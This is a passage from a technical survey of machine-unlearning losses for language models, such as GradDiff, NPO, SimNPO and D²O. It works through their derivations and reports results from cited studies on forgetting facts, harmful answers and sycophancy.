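Adding a retain term does not guarantee that ordinary answers survive. Let $g_f$ and $g_r$ be the gradients of $L_F$ and $L_R$. One GradDiff step changes the parameters by $\eta(g_f-\lambda g_r)$. For a small step, the change in a loss is approximately the dot product of its gradient and the change in the parameters, so

$$\Delta L_R\approx\eta\big(g_r\cdot g_f-\lambda\lVert g_r\rVert^2\big)$$

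The first part is the damage from gradient ascent, which is positive when the two gradients point in similar directions, and the second part is the repair.

Suppose that $g_f$ has length 10, $g_r$ has length 1, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.2, so they are only slightly aligned. Their dot product is 2, and the retain loss changes by $\eta(2-\lambda)$. With $\lambda=1$ it still rises at every step, and it falls only if $\lambda$ is above 2. The weight can also be too large. The forget loss changes by $\eta(100-2\lambda)$, so if $\lambda$ is above 50, each step lowers the forget loss instead of raising it.

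These limits move during training because the gradients change length. The forget gradient tends to grow as the unwanted answers become less likely. The retain gradient is close to zero at the start if the model already fits the retain data, as it does on TOFU, where Maini and colleagues first train the model on those same answers for five epochs. With the other numbers unchanged and $\lambda=1$, one step has these effects:

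| Length of $g_r$ | Damage | Repair | Change in retain loss | $\lambda$ needed to stop the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.01 | $+0.19\,\eta$ | 20 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | $+1\,\eta$ | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 10 | 25 | $-15\,\eta$ | 0.4 |

Gradient ascent damages good behaviour in proportion to the size of the retain gradient, while the retain term repairs it in proportion to the square of that size. On examples the model already fits well, this gradient starts small, so the retain term does almost nothing until gradient ascent has done some harm. It then keeps the harm at roughly the level where damage and repair balance. A KL term or parameter penalty starts even later, because its gradient is exactly zero at the first step whatever the data. A retain loss on examples that are new to the model can act from the first step.

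When Maini and colleagues tested GradDiff on TOFU, the model's general ability dropped drastically at first and then gradually recovered, while the forgetting partly reversed. They attribute this to an unstable balance between the two losses. Methods with a retain set did better than gradient ascent alone, but all of them lost ability, and some models began to produce gibberish after two epochs.

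The damage was greatest on questions similar to the forget set. When Llama 2 7B unlearned 5% of the invented authors with GradDiff, its answers deteriorated sharply for the other invented authors and less for real authors, while its general knowledge hardly changed. Maini and colleagues suggest that a retain set close in meaning to the forget set would protect best. For harmful behaviour, that would mean including innocent questions on sensitive subjects.

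GradDiff can also damage knowledge far from the forget set. When Agarwal and colleagues ran it on the smaller OLMo-1B with a standard optimiser, accuracy on the retained questions fell from 79% to 63%, and accuracy on general facts, which were not in the retain set, fell from 49% to under 1%. With the same loss, an optimiser that also uses estimates of the loss's curvature kept these figures at 78% and 38%, and the model forgot slightly more of the forget set. A poor GradDiff result can therefore be partly due to the optimiser.

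*Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024) reports that the model lost much of its ability under GradDiff in tests on TOFU. The paper attributes this to the gradient ascent term, and replacing that term with a bounded loss largely prevented it.

### Normalised gradient difference

If the right weight keeps changing, training can recompute it at every step. Bu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning as multi-task optimization*, propose dividing each gradient by its own length before combining them:

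$$\Delta\theta=\eta\left(\frac{g_f}{\lVert g_f\rVert}-\frac{g_r}{\lVert g_r\rVert}\right)$$

If $c$ is the cosine between the gradients, the retain loss now changes by approximately $-\eta\lVert g_r\rVert(1-c)$ and the forget loss by $+\eta\lVert g_f\rVert(1-c)$. Since $c$ is at most 1, a small enough step improves both losses unless the gradients point in exactly the same direction or one of them is zero. In the example with lengths 10 and 1, the retain loss falls by $0.8\,\eta$ and the forget loss rises by $8\,\eta$. Apart from the overall step size, the method is GradDiff with $\lambda=\lVert g_f\rVert/\lVert g_r\rVert$. In the example, $\lambda$ is 10, which is between the limits of 2 and 50. If $\lVert g_r\rVert$ shrinks to 0.1, $\lambda$ rises to 100 and the limits rise to 20 and 500.

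The guarantee covers only the examples used to compute the gradients. Training normally estimates the gradients from small batches, and when the true retain gradient is almost zero, dividing by its length mostly amplifies noise. The guarantee also requires a small step, so every ten steps Bu and colleagues measure the retain loss a little ahead of and behind the current parameters, fit a parabola through the values, and choose the learning rate that reaches the parabola's lowest point.

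They compared the method with GradDiff at three fixed weights on TOFU, where the task was to forget 10% of the authors. Each cell below shows how much the model's answers overlap with the true ones, first for the forgotten questions (lower is better) and then for the retained questions (higher is better).

| Model | GradDiff, $\lambda=0.11$ | GradDiff, $\lambda=1$ | GradDiff, $\lambda=9$ | Normalised |
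|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.03 / 0.31 | 0.81 / 0.99 | 0.02 / 0.75 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.01 / 0.32 | 0.81 / 0.85 | 0.00 / 0.72 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.41 / 0.52 | 0.95 / 0.94 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.01 / 1.00 |

No fixed weight works for all three models. Equal weights destroyed two thirds of Llama 2's retained answers and left Mistral almost untouched. The learning rate adjustment explains only part of the normalised method's improvement. Without it, the method still scored 0.61 on Phi-1.5's retained questions, about twice GradDiff's score with equal weights. On Falcon-1B, however, GradDiff with $\lambda=9$ did about as well as the normalised method.

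The normalised method did less well on BBC news articles. It nearly stopped Llama 2 from reciting them, but the model's score on questions about their content fell only from 0.76 to 0.46. Bu and colleagues' language model tests all concern facts and texts. To unlearn harmfulness, a model has to stop giving a kind of answer in any wording, so the score on questions about content is probably more relevant than the recitation result.

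### A loss with three parts

Yao and colleagues address harmful answers directly. Each training step combines three losses:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\epsilon_1\nabla L_{\text{fgt}}-\epsilon_2\nabla L_{\text{rdn}}-\epsilon_3\nabla L_{\text{nor}}$$

$L_{\text{fgt}}$ is gradient ascent on the harmful answers. $L_{\text{rdn}}$, the "random mismatch" loss, is ordinary training on the harmful prompts paired with irrelevant answers from the normal data. $L_{\text{nor}}$ is the KL term on normal prompts. An ordinary retain loss, as in GradDiff, was tried first in its place, but it did not preserve normal performance well.

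They give two reasons for the mismatch loss. A model can stop giving a harmful answer either by unlearning that answer or by losing the ability to write coherent text, and training on irrelevant but grammatical answers makes the first more likely. They also argue that the mismatch loss keeps unlearning going when the gradient on the harmful answer is small. This argument is weaker than it looks, because by their own approximation the mismatch loss contributes the dot product of the two gradients, which also vanishes as the harmful answer's gradient does, only more slowly.

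A better argument is that the extra loss directs the probability taken from a harmful answer towards a good one. In the four-answer example from the previous section, gradient ascent on harmful answer A changed the logits of A, harmful answer B, the refusal and gibberish by −0.50, +0.30, +0.15 and +0.05. An ordinary training step towards the refusal changes them by −0.50, −0.30, +0.85 and −0.05. The combined changes are −1, 0, +1 and 0, so B's logit no longer rises when A's falls. After three combined steps, the total probability of A and B is about 0.10, compared with 0.79 after three steps of gradient ascent alone.

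The same arithmetic applies to any target. The mismatch loss uses an irrelevant sentence, and Yao and colleagues also tried a fixed refusal, "I can't assist it.", as the answer to every harmful prompt. This refusal is technically a positive example, but a developer writes it only once.

The following table gives their results. The harmful rate and diversity were measured on the 200 unseen harmful prompts. The reward scores are for answers to 200 questions from TruthfulQA, the source of the normal data. "Similarity" compares those answers with the original model's, and higher means closer.

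| Model and training | Harmful rate | Diversity | Reward score | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OPT-1.3B**, original | 53% | 0.80 | −3.60 | −0.78 |
| Fine-tuned on books | 34.5% | 0.58 | −5.26 | −1.14 |
| Ascent + KL ("GA") | 3% | 0.10 | −3.84 | −1.03 |
| Ascent + KL + mismatch | 7% | 0.82 | −2.98 | −0.94 |
| Ascent + KL + refusal | 3% | 0.82 | −3.26 | −1.08 |
| **Llama 2 7B**, original | 51.5% | 0.36 | −3.34 | −0.42 |
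| Fine-tuned on books | 52.5% | 0.40 | −2.94 | −0.44 |
| Ascent + KL ("GA") | 1% | 0.96 | −4.25 | −0.69 |
| Ascent + KL + mismatch | 3% | 0.17 | −3.44 | −1.32 |

Every version with gradient ascent cut the rate of harmful answers on unseen prompts from about half to a few per cent. The differences between the versions are much less certain, because 3% and 7% are only 6 and 14 answers out of 200.

The harmful rate does not measure what the models say instead. On OPT-1.3B, ascent with KL mostly produced a single repeated character, and adding either the mismatch loss or the refusal restored varied text. On Llama 2, the version with the mismatch loss was the one that mostly repeated a character, so this loss does not reliably produce coherent sentences. A model can also have a low harmful rate because it writes about something else. Fine-tuning OPT-2.7B on novels alone, with no harmful examples,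 cut its rate from 52.5% to 16%.

Yao and colleagues point out that a developer could instead leave the training unchanged, detect nonsense in the output and replace it with a refusal. They applied such a filter to the sample answers in their paper, so the refusals shown there may come from the filter rather than the model.

Yao and colleagues conclude that ordinary answers remained about as useful as before. The reward scores support this for most rows, but not for Llama 2 with ascent and KL, which lost 0.9 points. OPT-1.3B is also a poor test, because its answers were already bad. When asked whether it was human, the original model produced a string of capitals about not having a real human brain, and the version trained with the mismatch loss produced a remark about the user's father and first birthday. The reward model scored the mismatch version's answers higher on average. Yao and colleagues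 attribute this to chance in sampling, but training on TruthfulQA answers, even mismatched ones, may also have taught the model the style of those answers.

Because the models sample words at random, even the original Llama 2 has a similarity score of only −0.42 when compared with itself. With the mismatch loss the score fell to −1.32, so the ordinary answers had changed considerably, although their average reward was almost the same.

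These results also took a lot of tuning. For ascent with KL, the weight of the KL term relative to the ascent term was 2 on OPT-1.3B, 10 on OPT-2.7B and 20 on Llama 2. On OPT-1.3B, the learning rate with the mismatch loss was a tenth of the rate without it, so comparing those two rows does not isolate the effect of the mismatch loss.

### The format shortcut

The choice of normal data matters as much as its weight. Yao and colleagues found that when the harmful examples are questions and answers but the normal data has a very different format, such as book text, the model can learn to choose its output from the format alone. It then answers any question with nonsense and continues any story as before. Both losses are low, even though the model has not learned to tell harmful questions from harmless ones. They therefore matched the formats by pairing the questions in PKU-SafeRLHF with those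 in TruthfulQA.

Matching the format removes only the most obvious shortcut. The model can lower its loss by using any feature that separates the two datasets, and harmful questions also differ from TruthfulQA questions in subject, tone and wording. Yao and colleagues rely on such differences in a related experiment on false answers, writing that the model only needs to learn, from the difference between two sets of questions, which ones to answer.

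Their main tests cannot rule out this kind of shortcut for harmfulness, because the unseen harmful prompts come from the same dataset as the forget set, and the ordinary prompts come from the same dataset as the normal data. A model that had only learned to tell PKU-SafeRLHF from TruthfulQA would pass. Detecting such a shortcut requires prompts from a third source, such as harmless questions that resemble the harmful ones.

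## Negative preference optimisation

GradDiff keeps gradient ascent's forget loss and adds a second loss to counteract it. Zhang and colleagues' negative preference optimisation (NPO) changes the forget loss instead.

### From DPO to NPO

The DPO loss compares $\beta\log\rho_\theta$ for a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, where $\rho_\theta$ is again an answer's probability relative to the reference model. A forget set supplies $y_l$ but no $y_w$. Zhang and colleagues drop the term for $y_w$, which has the same effect as assuming that the missing good answer is exactly as likely as it was before training. With a factor of $2/\beta$ in front, this gives

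$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}(\theta)=-\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_F}\big[\log\sigma(-\beta\log\rho_\theta)\big]=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_F}\big[\log(1+\rho_\theta^{\,\beta})\big]$$

At the start of training, $\rho_\theta=1$ and the loss is $(2/\beta)\log 2$, or about 13.9 at the common setting $\beta=0.1$. The loss approaches zero as the bad answer's probability does but, unlike the gradient ascent loss, it cannot go below zero.

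The gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}=\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_F}\big[W\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big],\qquad W=\frac{2\rho_\theta^{\,\beta}}{1+\rho_\theta^{\,\beta}}$$

Without $W$, this is the gradient used in gradient ascent. The loss has the factor $2/\beta$ so that the weight $W$ is 1 at the start of training. The weight shrinks towards 0 as the answer becomes less likely than under the reference model, and would rise towards 2 if the answer became more likely.

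The constant $\beta$ sets how soon the weight $W$ shrinks. When an answer has fallen to a tenth of its original probability, $W$ is 0.18 at $\beta=1$, 0.89 at $\beta=0.1$ and 0.99 at $\beta=0.01$. In the limit $\beta=0$, $\rho_\theta^{\,\beta}$ is 1 for any ratio, so the weight never shrinks and NPO becomes gradient ascent. This also follows from the loss, which for small $\beta$ is approximately $(2/\beta)\log 2+\log\rho_\theta$ and so differs from the gradient ascent loss only by terms that stay constant during training.

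### How much slower NPO drifts

Suppose that a step with full weight lowers the log-probability of the bad answer by 1. Gradient ascent then lowers it by $t$ in $t$ steps. Under NPO each step lowers it by $W$, which soon becomes approximately $2\rho_\theta^{\,\beta}$. Solving for the total fall gives roughly $\tfrac{1}{\beta}\log(1+2\beta t)$. The exact values for $\beta=0.1$ are close to this:

| Steps | Fall in log-probability, gradient ascent | Fall in log-probability, NPO |
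|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 8 |
| 100 | 100 | 29 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 53 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 76 |

Over the first few steps, gradient ascent and NPO barely differ. After that, taking ten times as many steps adds only about 23 to NPO's total fall, so the number of steps NPO needs grows exponentially with the size of the fall. This is what Zhang and colleagues mean by "exponentially slower" divergence. Their proof covers only linear classifiers with two labels.

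A logarithm grows slowly but has no upper limit, so NPO slows the drift but doesn't stop it. In pilot runs for *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024), Łucki, Wei and colleagues found that plain NPO quickly diverged and ruined the model's general ability, so they added a retain loss.

NPO also does not specify where the lost probability goes. For a single forget example, its gradient points in the same direction as that of gradient ascent, because $W$ only scales it. In the earlier example with four possible answers, the probability taken from harmful answer A would still go mostly to harmful answer B. At $\beta=0.1$ this would hardly be slower than under gradient ascent, since $W$ would still be 0.81 by the time A had fallen from 0.50 to 0.01. With many examples, the weights do affect the direction of the combined gradient, because they give more weight to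 the answers that the model has unlearned least.

### Tests on invented authors

Zhang and colleagues tested NPO on TOFU with Llama 2 7B Chat, using the benchmark's two main scores.

Forget quality compares the unlearned model with the retrained one. Each model's ratio for a forgotten question is the average probability of five wrong answers divided by the probability of a correct paraphrase, with probabilities adjusted for length. Forget quality is the p-value of a statistical test of whether the two models' ratios could come from the same distribution. Zhang and colleagues count anything above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. Model utility is the harmonic mean of nine measures of the answers about retained authors, real authors and world facts, so one score near zero pulls the total close to zero.

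Each method ran for ten epochs with five random seeds and was compared at the epoch where it had its best forget quality. When the task was to forget 5% of the authors, only the versions of NPO, with or without a retain loss, had a forget quality above 0.05. At 10%, only NPO with a retain loss combined meaningful forgetting with good utility. Gradient ascent and GradDiff stayed below 0.05 on both tasks.

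*Simplicity Prevails* (Fan, Liu et al., 2024), which shares three authors with the NPO paper, gives exact figures for the same model and tasks. The rows for NPO and SimNPO, a variant introduced in *Simplicity Prevails*, include a retain loss. "Retained answers" is the overlap between the model's answers about retained authors and the true ones.

| Method | Forget quality, 5% | Utility, 5% | Retained answers, 5% | Forget quality, 10% | Utility, 10% | Retained answers, 10% |
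|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Gradient ascent | $2\times10^{-9}$ | 0.00 | 0.00 | $2\times10^{-16}$ | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GradDiff | $4\times10^{-9}$ | 0.56 | 0.42 | $4\times10^{-15}$ | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| NPO | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| SimNPO | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.54 |

NPO scores much higher than GradDiff on forget quality, but their utility scores are within 0.01 of each other, and the model lost about half of its retained answers with both methods. However, NPO preserved answers about real authors much better, with an overlap of 0.91 at the 5% level against 0.59 for GradDiff.

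Forgetting half of the authors was harder. With equal weights on the two losses, NPO with a retain loss reached a forget quality of only about 0.001, though every other method did much worse. When Zhang and colleagues raised the weight of the retain loss to 5, forget quality passed 0.05 and utility stayed above 0.55. With a weight of 12, the same was true when the model had to forget 90% of the authors.

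Surprisingly, a retain loss can improve forgetting. On the 10% task, forget quality rose as the weight of the retain loss increased from 0 to 2, then fell as the weight approached 5. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the retain loss preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes the facts in it. The model then writes fluent sentences with the wrong details, much as the retrained model does.

TOFU tests whether a model has forgotten facts, not whether it has stopped behaving harmfully. A fluent wrong answer is ideal when the question is where an invented author was born, but a new answer to a harmful prompt could be just as fluent and still harmful. TOFU's utility comparison applies best to alignment, and it shows a small advantage for NPO over GradDiff.

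### Long answers lose the push early

The weight $W$ depends on the probability of the whole answer. If each of its $T$ tokens becomes half as likely, the ratio $\rho_\theta$ becomes $2^{-T}$. The table gives the resulting weight at $\beta=0.1$ and how far each token's probability must fall before $W$ drops to 0.1.

| Tokens in the answer | $W$ when every token's probability has halved | Fall in each token's probability that brings $W$ to 0.1 |
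|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.83 | 99.7% |
| 20 | 0.40 | 77% |
| 50 | 0.06 | 45% |
| 100 | 0.002 | 26% |
| 200 | 0.000002 | 14% |

The gradient weight on a 100-token answer therefore falls by nine tenths once each token is about a quarter less likely than before. A token that started at a probability of 0.9 would then be at about 0.67 and would still be the most likely token. The exact 100-token answer has become trillions of times less likely, but the model may still write something very close to it. Longer answers also have more tokens contributing to the gradient, but five times as many tokens cannot make up for a weight 200 times smaller.

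This result comes from a calculation rather than an experiment. It could be one reason NPO might bring only weak gains in alignment, since harmful answers in public datasets are often long. Lowering $\beta$ would help. At $\beta=0.01$, the 100-token answer with halved token probabilities still has a weight of 0.67, but NPO would then be almost the same as gradient ascent for short answers.

Fan and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion, that NPO unlearns long answers faster than short ones. They estimate that the number of steps needed to halve the average token probability is proportional to

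$$\frac{2^{\beta T}-1}{\beta T^2}$$

The number of steps needed falls as answers get longer while $\beta T$ is small. At $\beta=0.1$, it is lowest at a little over 20 tokens and then rises steeply, so a 100-token answer needs about 14 times as many steps as a 20-token one.

A measurement also supports them. When NPO unlearned 5% of TOFU, forget quality was 0.81 on the longer half of the answers and 0.58 on the shorter half. The two results are compatible if unlearning that stops early leaves long answers close to those of the retrained model, since forget quality measures that closeness. In alignment, stopping early is a problem if the model still gives harmful answers at that point.

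### SimNPO

Fan and colleagues trace NPO's weaknesses to the reference model. Because $W$ depends only on the ratio of an answer's current probability to its original one, unlearning weakens after the same proportional fall whether the model had memorised the answer or barely learned it. To test this, they trained a model on only half of a forget set and then applied NPO to both halves. Forget quality was 0.47 on the unseen half and 0.00 on the memorised half. They also point out that $W$ is close to 1 for every example early in unlearning, so NPO initially behaves like gradient ascent and can do much of its damage then.

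Their remedy, SimNPO, replaces the ratio with the model's own probability, averaged over the length of the answer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimNPO}}(\theta)=-\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_F}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(-\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\gamma\Big)\Big]$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer. The margin $\gamma$ makes the unlearning stricter when it is above zero, but Fan and colleagues set it to 0 by default. With $\bar p=\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^{1/|y|}$, the geometric mean of the token probabilities, the weight on the gradient ascent gradient becomes

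$$W'=\frac{2\bar p^{\,\beta}}{1+\bar p^{\,\beta}}\cdot\frac{1}{|y|}$$

The first factor no longer depends on length. At $\beta=2.5$, which is within the range searched for TOFU, it is 0.73 when the average token has a probability of 0.8 and 0.18 when that probability is 0.4, whether the answer has 20 tokens or 200. The second factor turns the sum of the token gradients into an average. As $\beta$ goes to zero, the method becomes gradient ascent with each answer's loss divided by its length, and even this improved forget quality over GradDiff.

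In the experiment with the half-memorised forget set, SimNPO scored 0.70 on both halves and had a utility of 0.57, compared with 0.49 for NPO. It also beat NPO on the standard TOFU tasks, though it improved utility by only 0.01 at the 5% level.

Without a reference model, nothing in the SimNPO loss limits how far the model moves from the original. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) points out this problem and reports a stark loss of utility even with a retain loss. In *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026), accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 58.5% to 49.5% after SimNPO. It fell further after NPO (to 43.7%) and GradDiff (to 42.6%).

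### Weighting individual tokens

SimNPO still gives every token in an answer the same weight. Several papers from 2026 change this. Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBURN*, apply the loss to each token separately and replace the reference model's probability with $1-p$, where $p$ is the current model's own probability for the token. Training treats this $1-p$ as a constant. The weight on each token's gradient is then

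$$w=\frac{\beta\,p^{\,\beta}}{p^{\,\beta}+(1-p)^{\,\beta}}$$

divided by the length of the answer. A confident token gets a strong push, and a token that the model has already made unlikely gets almost none. At $\beta=4$, the weight at $p=0.1$ is less than a thousandth of the weight at $p=0.9$.

The method resembles some older ones. At $\beta=1$, the loss for a token equals Welleck and colleagues' unlikelihood loss, $-\log(1-p)$, but the gradients differ by a factor of $1-p$ because CALIBURN holds the denominator constant. The weight at $\beta=1$ is $p$, so the method is a special case of Wang and colleagues' approach, which multiplies each token's loss by a power of its probability.

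Yang and colleagues compared the methods on two tasks, using only the material to be forgotten. In one, they tried to remove hazardous biology knowledge from Zephyr 7B, and measured that knowledge with multiple-choice questions from the WMDP benchmark. In the other, they tried to make Llama 3.2 3B forget the Harry Potter books.

| Method | Hazardous biology (lower is better) | MMLU after biology | Harry Potter knowledge (lower is better) | MMLU after Harry Potter |
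|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 63.7 | 58.1 | 40.0 | 60.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.7 | 25.3 | 0.0 | 24.9 |
| NPO | 62.7 | 56.9 | 25.2 | 54.8 |
| SimNPO | 27.1 | 47.4 | 6.9 | 51.8 |
| CALIBURN | 28.4 | 51.4 | 2.3 | 52.2 |

Gradient ascent reduced scores on both multiple-choice tests to roughly the 25% expected from random guessing, while NPO removed almost none of the biology knowledge. CALIBURN and SimNPO each removed most of it, but also lowered MMLU scores by between six and eleven points.

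The NPO result fits the length calculation. The biology texts were up to 512 tokens long, and at $\beta=0.1$ a text that long loses nine tenths of its weight in the gradient when each token's probability has fallen by only 6%. But length cannot be the whole explanation, because Fan and colleagues ran NPO on the same model and benchmark and cut accuracy on the biology questions to 26%, with MMLU falling from 59% to 44%. They trained the whole model and used a retain loss, whereas Yang and colleagues trained only selected layers. NPO also removed less knowledge of Harry Potter when the training data was 132 short questions and answers instead of the books, although that dataset was also much smaller.

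A further test on those short questions measured the effect of each of CALIBURN's two changes. The full method cut the Harry Potter score from 40.0 to 0.7. The score was 21.2 with a fixed reference model in place of $1-p$, and 35.0 with one weight for the whole answer, so weighting each token separately contributed more than removing the reference model.

A token's probability doesn't measure how harmful it is. In most answers the model is very confident about small grammatical words, so CALIBURN pushes hard on those too. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) instead trains a scorer to identify the tokens that matter for forgetting. It uses the scores to reweight the tokens within each forget answer under NPO or SimNPO, keeping their total weight the same.

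Ling, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Sycophancy Improves Machine Creativity in Large Language Models*, apply these losses to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever opinion the user has expressed. They told a model to be sycophantic, recorded its answers to 400 prompts, and used the original prompts with these answers as the forget set. Such answers tend to open with a phrase like "You are absolutely right!", and the loss acted disproportionately on the first few tokens. A model can lower the loss by dropping the opening phrase while still agreeing with the user. Their version of SimNPO, p-NPO, therefore gives the first 15 tokens at most a tenth of the normal weight.

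They then measured how often the models chose the user's stated view on philosophy questions, a subject missing from the forget set:

| Model | Before | NPO | SimNPO | p-NPO | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95% | 64% | 44% | 43% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 97% | 96% | 88% | 84% | 36% |

MMLU scores changed by less than half a point in every case. These results are more relevant to alignment than those on TOFU, because the models changed their behaviour on a new subject. NPO had a substantial effect on one model and almost none on the other. Most of the improvement over NPO came from SimNPO, and the special treatment of opening tokens added only a little. Harmful answers also often begin with stock phrases, so the same shortcut may exist for them.

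### KTO

NPO resembles Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which also works without preference pairs. KTO (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) trains on single answers, each labelled desirable or undesirable. It is named after the psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people judge gains and losses against a reference point. KTO matched DPO with up to 90% fewer desirable answers but, unlike NPO, it is not a method for negative examples alone.

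For an undesirable answer, the KTO loss as *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) writes it out is equivalent to

$$\lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(\log\rho_\theta-z_0)\big)$$

where $\lambda_U$ sets how much undesirable answers count. The reference point $z_0$ is the KL divergence between the current model and the reference model, so the loss judges an answer against the model's overall drift. If $s$ is the value of the sigmoid and $z_0=0$, KTO minimises $s$ while NPO minimises $-\log(1-s)$, leaving constants aside. The two are nearly equal once the bad answer is rare. They differ most when it has become much more likely than it was under the reference model, where KTO's gradient vanishes and NPO's is at its strongest.

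Zhang and colleagues also built a version of KTO that uses only the forget set. Its loss is the NPO loss with KTO's reference point added. On TOFU, it did not reach a forget quality of 0.05 at either the 5% or the 10% level.

### Distributional Dispreference Optimization

Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Negating Negatives*, worked on harmful answers from the start. They observe that the preferred answers in safety datasets are often harmful themselves, so DPO can teach a model the wrong thing. Their method, Distributional Dispreference Optimization (D²O), keeps the human-labelled bad answers and fills the place of the preferred answer with $K$ answers $\hat y_i$ that the model has written itself:

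$$-\log\sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log\rho_\theta(x,\hat y_i)-\alpha\log\rho_\theta(x,y_l)\Big)$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets how strongly the loss penalises the bad answer. The first term, which NPO lacks, directs the probability taken from the bad answer towards other answers. Without this term, and with $\alpha=\beta$, the loss becomes $\log(1+\rho_\theta^{\,\beta})$, which is the NPO loss apart from the factor $2/\beta$. Duan and colleagues ran this reduced version as one of their comparisons, so their results include a direct test of the NPO loss on harmful answers.

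They trained Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model, on about 14,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, with $K=11$ and both constants at 0.1. Reward models trained on the same dataset scored harmfulness (lower is better) and helpfulness (higher is better). GPT-4 judged how often each model's answer beat the original Alpaca's. Ties do not count as wins, so a win rate below 50% does not mean the model got worse.

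| Training | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Alpaca | 1.36 | −11.86 | – |
| Gradient ascent | 1.21 | −12.01 | 20% |
| NPO loss (no self-written answers) | −0.91 | −13.49 | 34% |
| D²O, self-written answers without instructions | 1.09 | −12.45 | 22% |
| DPO with the self-written answers | −2.97 | −11.88 | 52% |
| D²O | −4.27 | −13.17 | 62% |

The NPO loss reduced harmfulness far more than gradient ascent did, but it also reduced helpfulness more. The full method reduced harmfulness much further, and two human annotators who rated answers to 200 prompts also found it the least harmful of the three models they compared.

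D²O has the model generate its own answers under various instructions, including moral ones, so that the answers are reasonably harmless from the start. In the row without instructions, almost all of the improvement disappeared, and the result was worse than with no self-written answers at all. This complicates the claim that negative examples are enough, because the method needs no human-written good answers but does depend on a model that can already produce acceptable ones when told to. The self-written answers also require more computation, since they increase the training set from 28,000 answers to 168,000.

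Better positive examples mainly improved helpfulness. When Duan and colleagues trained another model, Phi-3-mini, and used GPT-4o to select higher-quality self-written answers, helpfulness rose from −2.16 to 0.78, while harmfulness hardly changed (from −15.13 to −15.35).

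## The three losses compared, and the choice of examples

Feng and colleagues run gradient ascent, GradDiff and NPO on the same preference data, so theirs is the most direct comparison of the three losses for alignment. Unlearning every bad answer in the forget set improved their models only a little. They therefore propose Unlearning to Align (U2A), a method for choosing which bad answers to unlearn and how strongly.

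### Training the bad answers in

The two main models are Llama 2 7B Chat and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (Llama 2 and Llama 3 from here on). Meta had already given both safety training, so they would normally refuse many harmful requests. Feng and colleagues fine-tune each model on a mixture containing 65% bad answers for SafeRLHF and 70% for UltraFeedback. After this fine-tuning, both models comply with about 85% of harmful requests, as measured by ASR-Answer.

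The forget set contains 65% of the bad answers on SafeRLHF and 80% on UltraFeedback. On SafeRLHF, the forget set is about 42% of all the answers, and bad answers still make up 39% of the rest of the mixture. On UltraFeedback, they make up 32% of the rest.

Feng and colleagues chose these shares for SafeRLHF by testing 40 combinations and scoring each resulting model with a reward model. For most mixtures, a forget set with 65% of the bad answers gave better results than one with 80%. They attribute this to an unbalanced mixture, but it is a hint that removing more bad answers does not always help.

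The set-up favours unlearning in two ways. The model was trained on these exact answers only a short time earlier, so gradient ascent can undo some of that training here. The model also retains a tendency to refuse from before that training, so probability removed from a harmful answer is more likely to shift to a refusal.

### Results without selection

The table below gives the results when each loss treats the whole forget set alike. Win rates are length-controlled.

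| Training | SafeRLHF, Llama 3: reward | SafeRLHF, Llama 3: ASR-Answer | UltraFeedback, Llama 2: reward | UltraFeedback, Llama 2: win rate | UltraFeedback, Llama 3: reward | UltraFeedback, Llama 3: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | −19.8 | 85% | −8.6 | 11.9% | −5.0 | 10.6% |
| Retrained | −17.9 | 74% | −7.7 | 15.3% | −3.3 | 15.5% |
| Gradient ascent | −18.0 | 83% | −8.3 | 11.7% | −4.8 | 13.1% |
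| GradDiff | −18.5 | 83% | −8.0 | 14.5% | −2.3 | 17.9% |
| NPO | −18.0 | 86% | −8.2 | 13.5% | −4.6 | 12.6% |

On SafeRLHF, gradient ascent and NPO achieve about 95% of the retrained model's gain in reward, which is close to complete success by the standard of data deletion. Yet the models remain almost as harmful as before. ASR-Answer falls by two points with gradient ascent and GradDiff, and rises by one point with NPO.

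On UltraFeedback, GradDiff performs best of the three on both models, and on Llama 3 it beats the retrained model. Its retain term probably explains this. Feng and colleagues define the retain set as a sample resembling the rest of the mixture, and on UltraFeedback about two thirds of the rest are preferred answers. GradDiff would then learn from good examples as well as bad ones. On SafeRLHF the same definition would put many harmful answers into the retain set, which may be why GradDiff has the lowest reward there.

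The losses ranked differently again in an earlier version of the study, which used a different reward model and data split. On SafeRLHF, gradient ascent gave the highest reward for Llama 2, and GradDiff gave the highest for Llama 3, where it cut ASR-Answer from 92% to 64%. NPO left the reward almost unchanged on both models. These results don't support a general ranking of the three losses.

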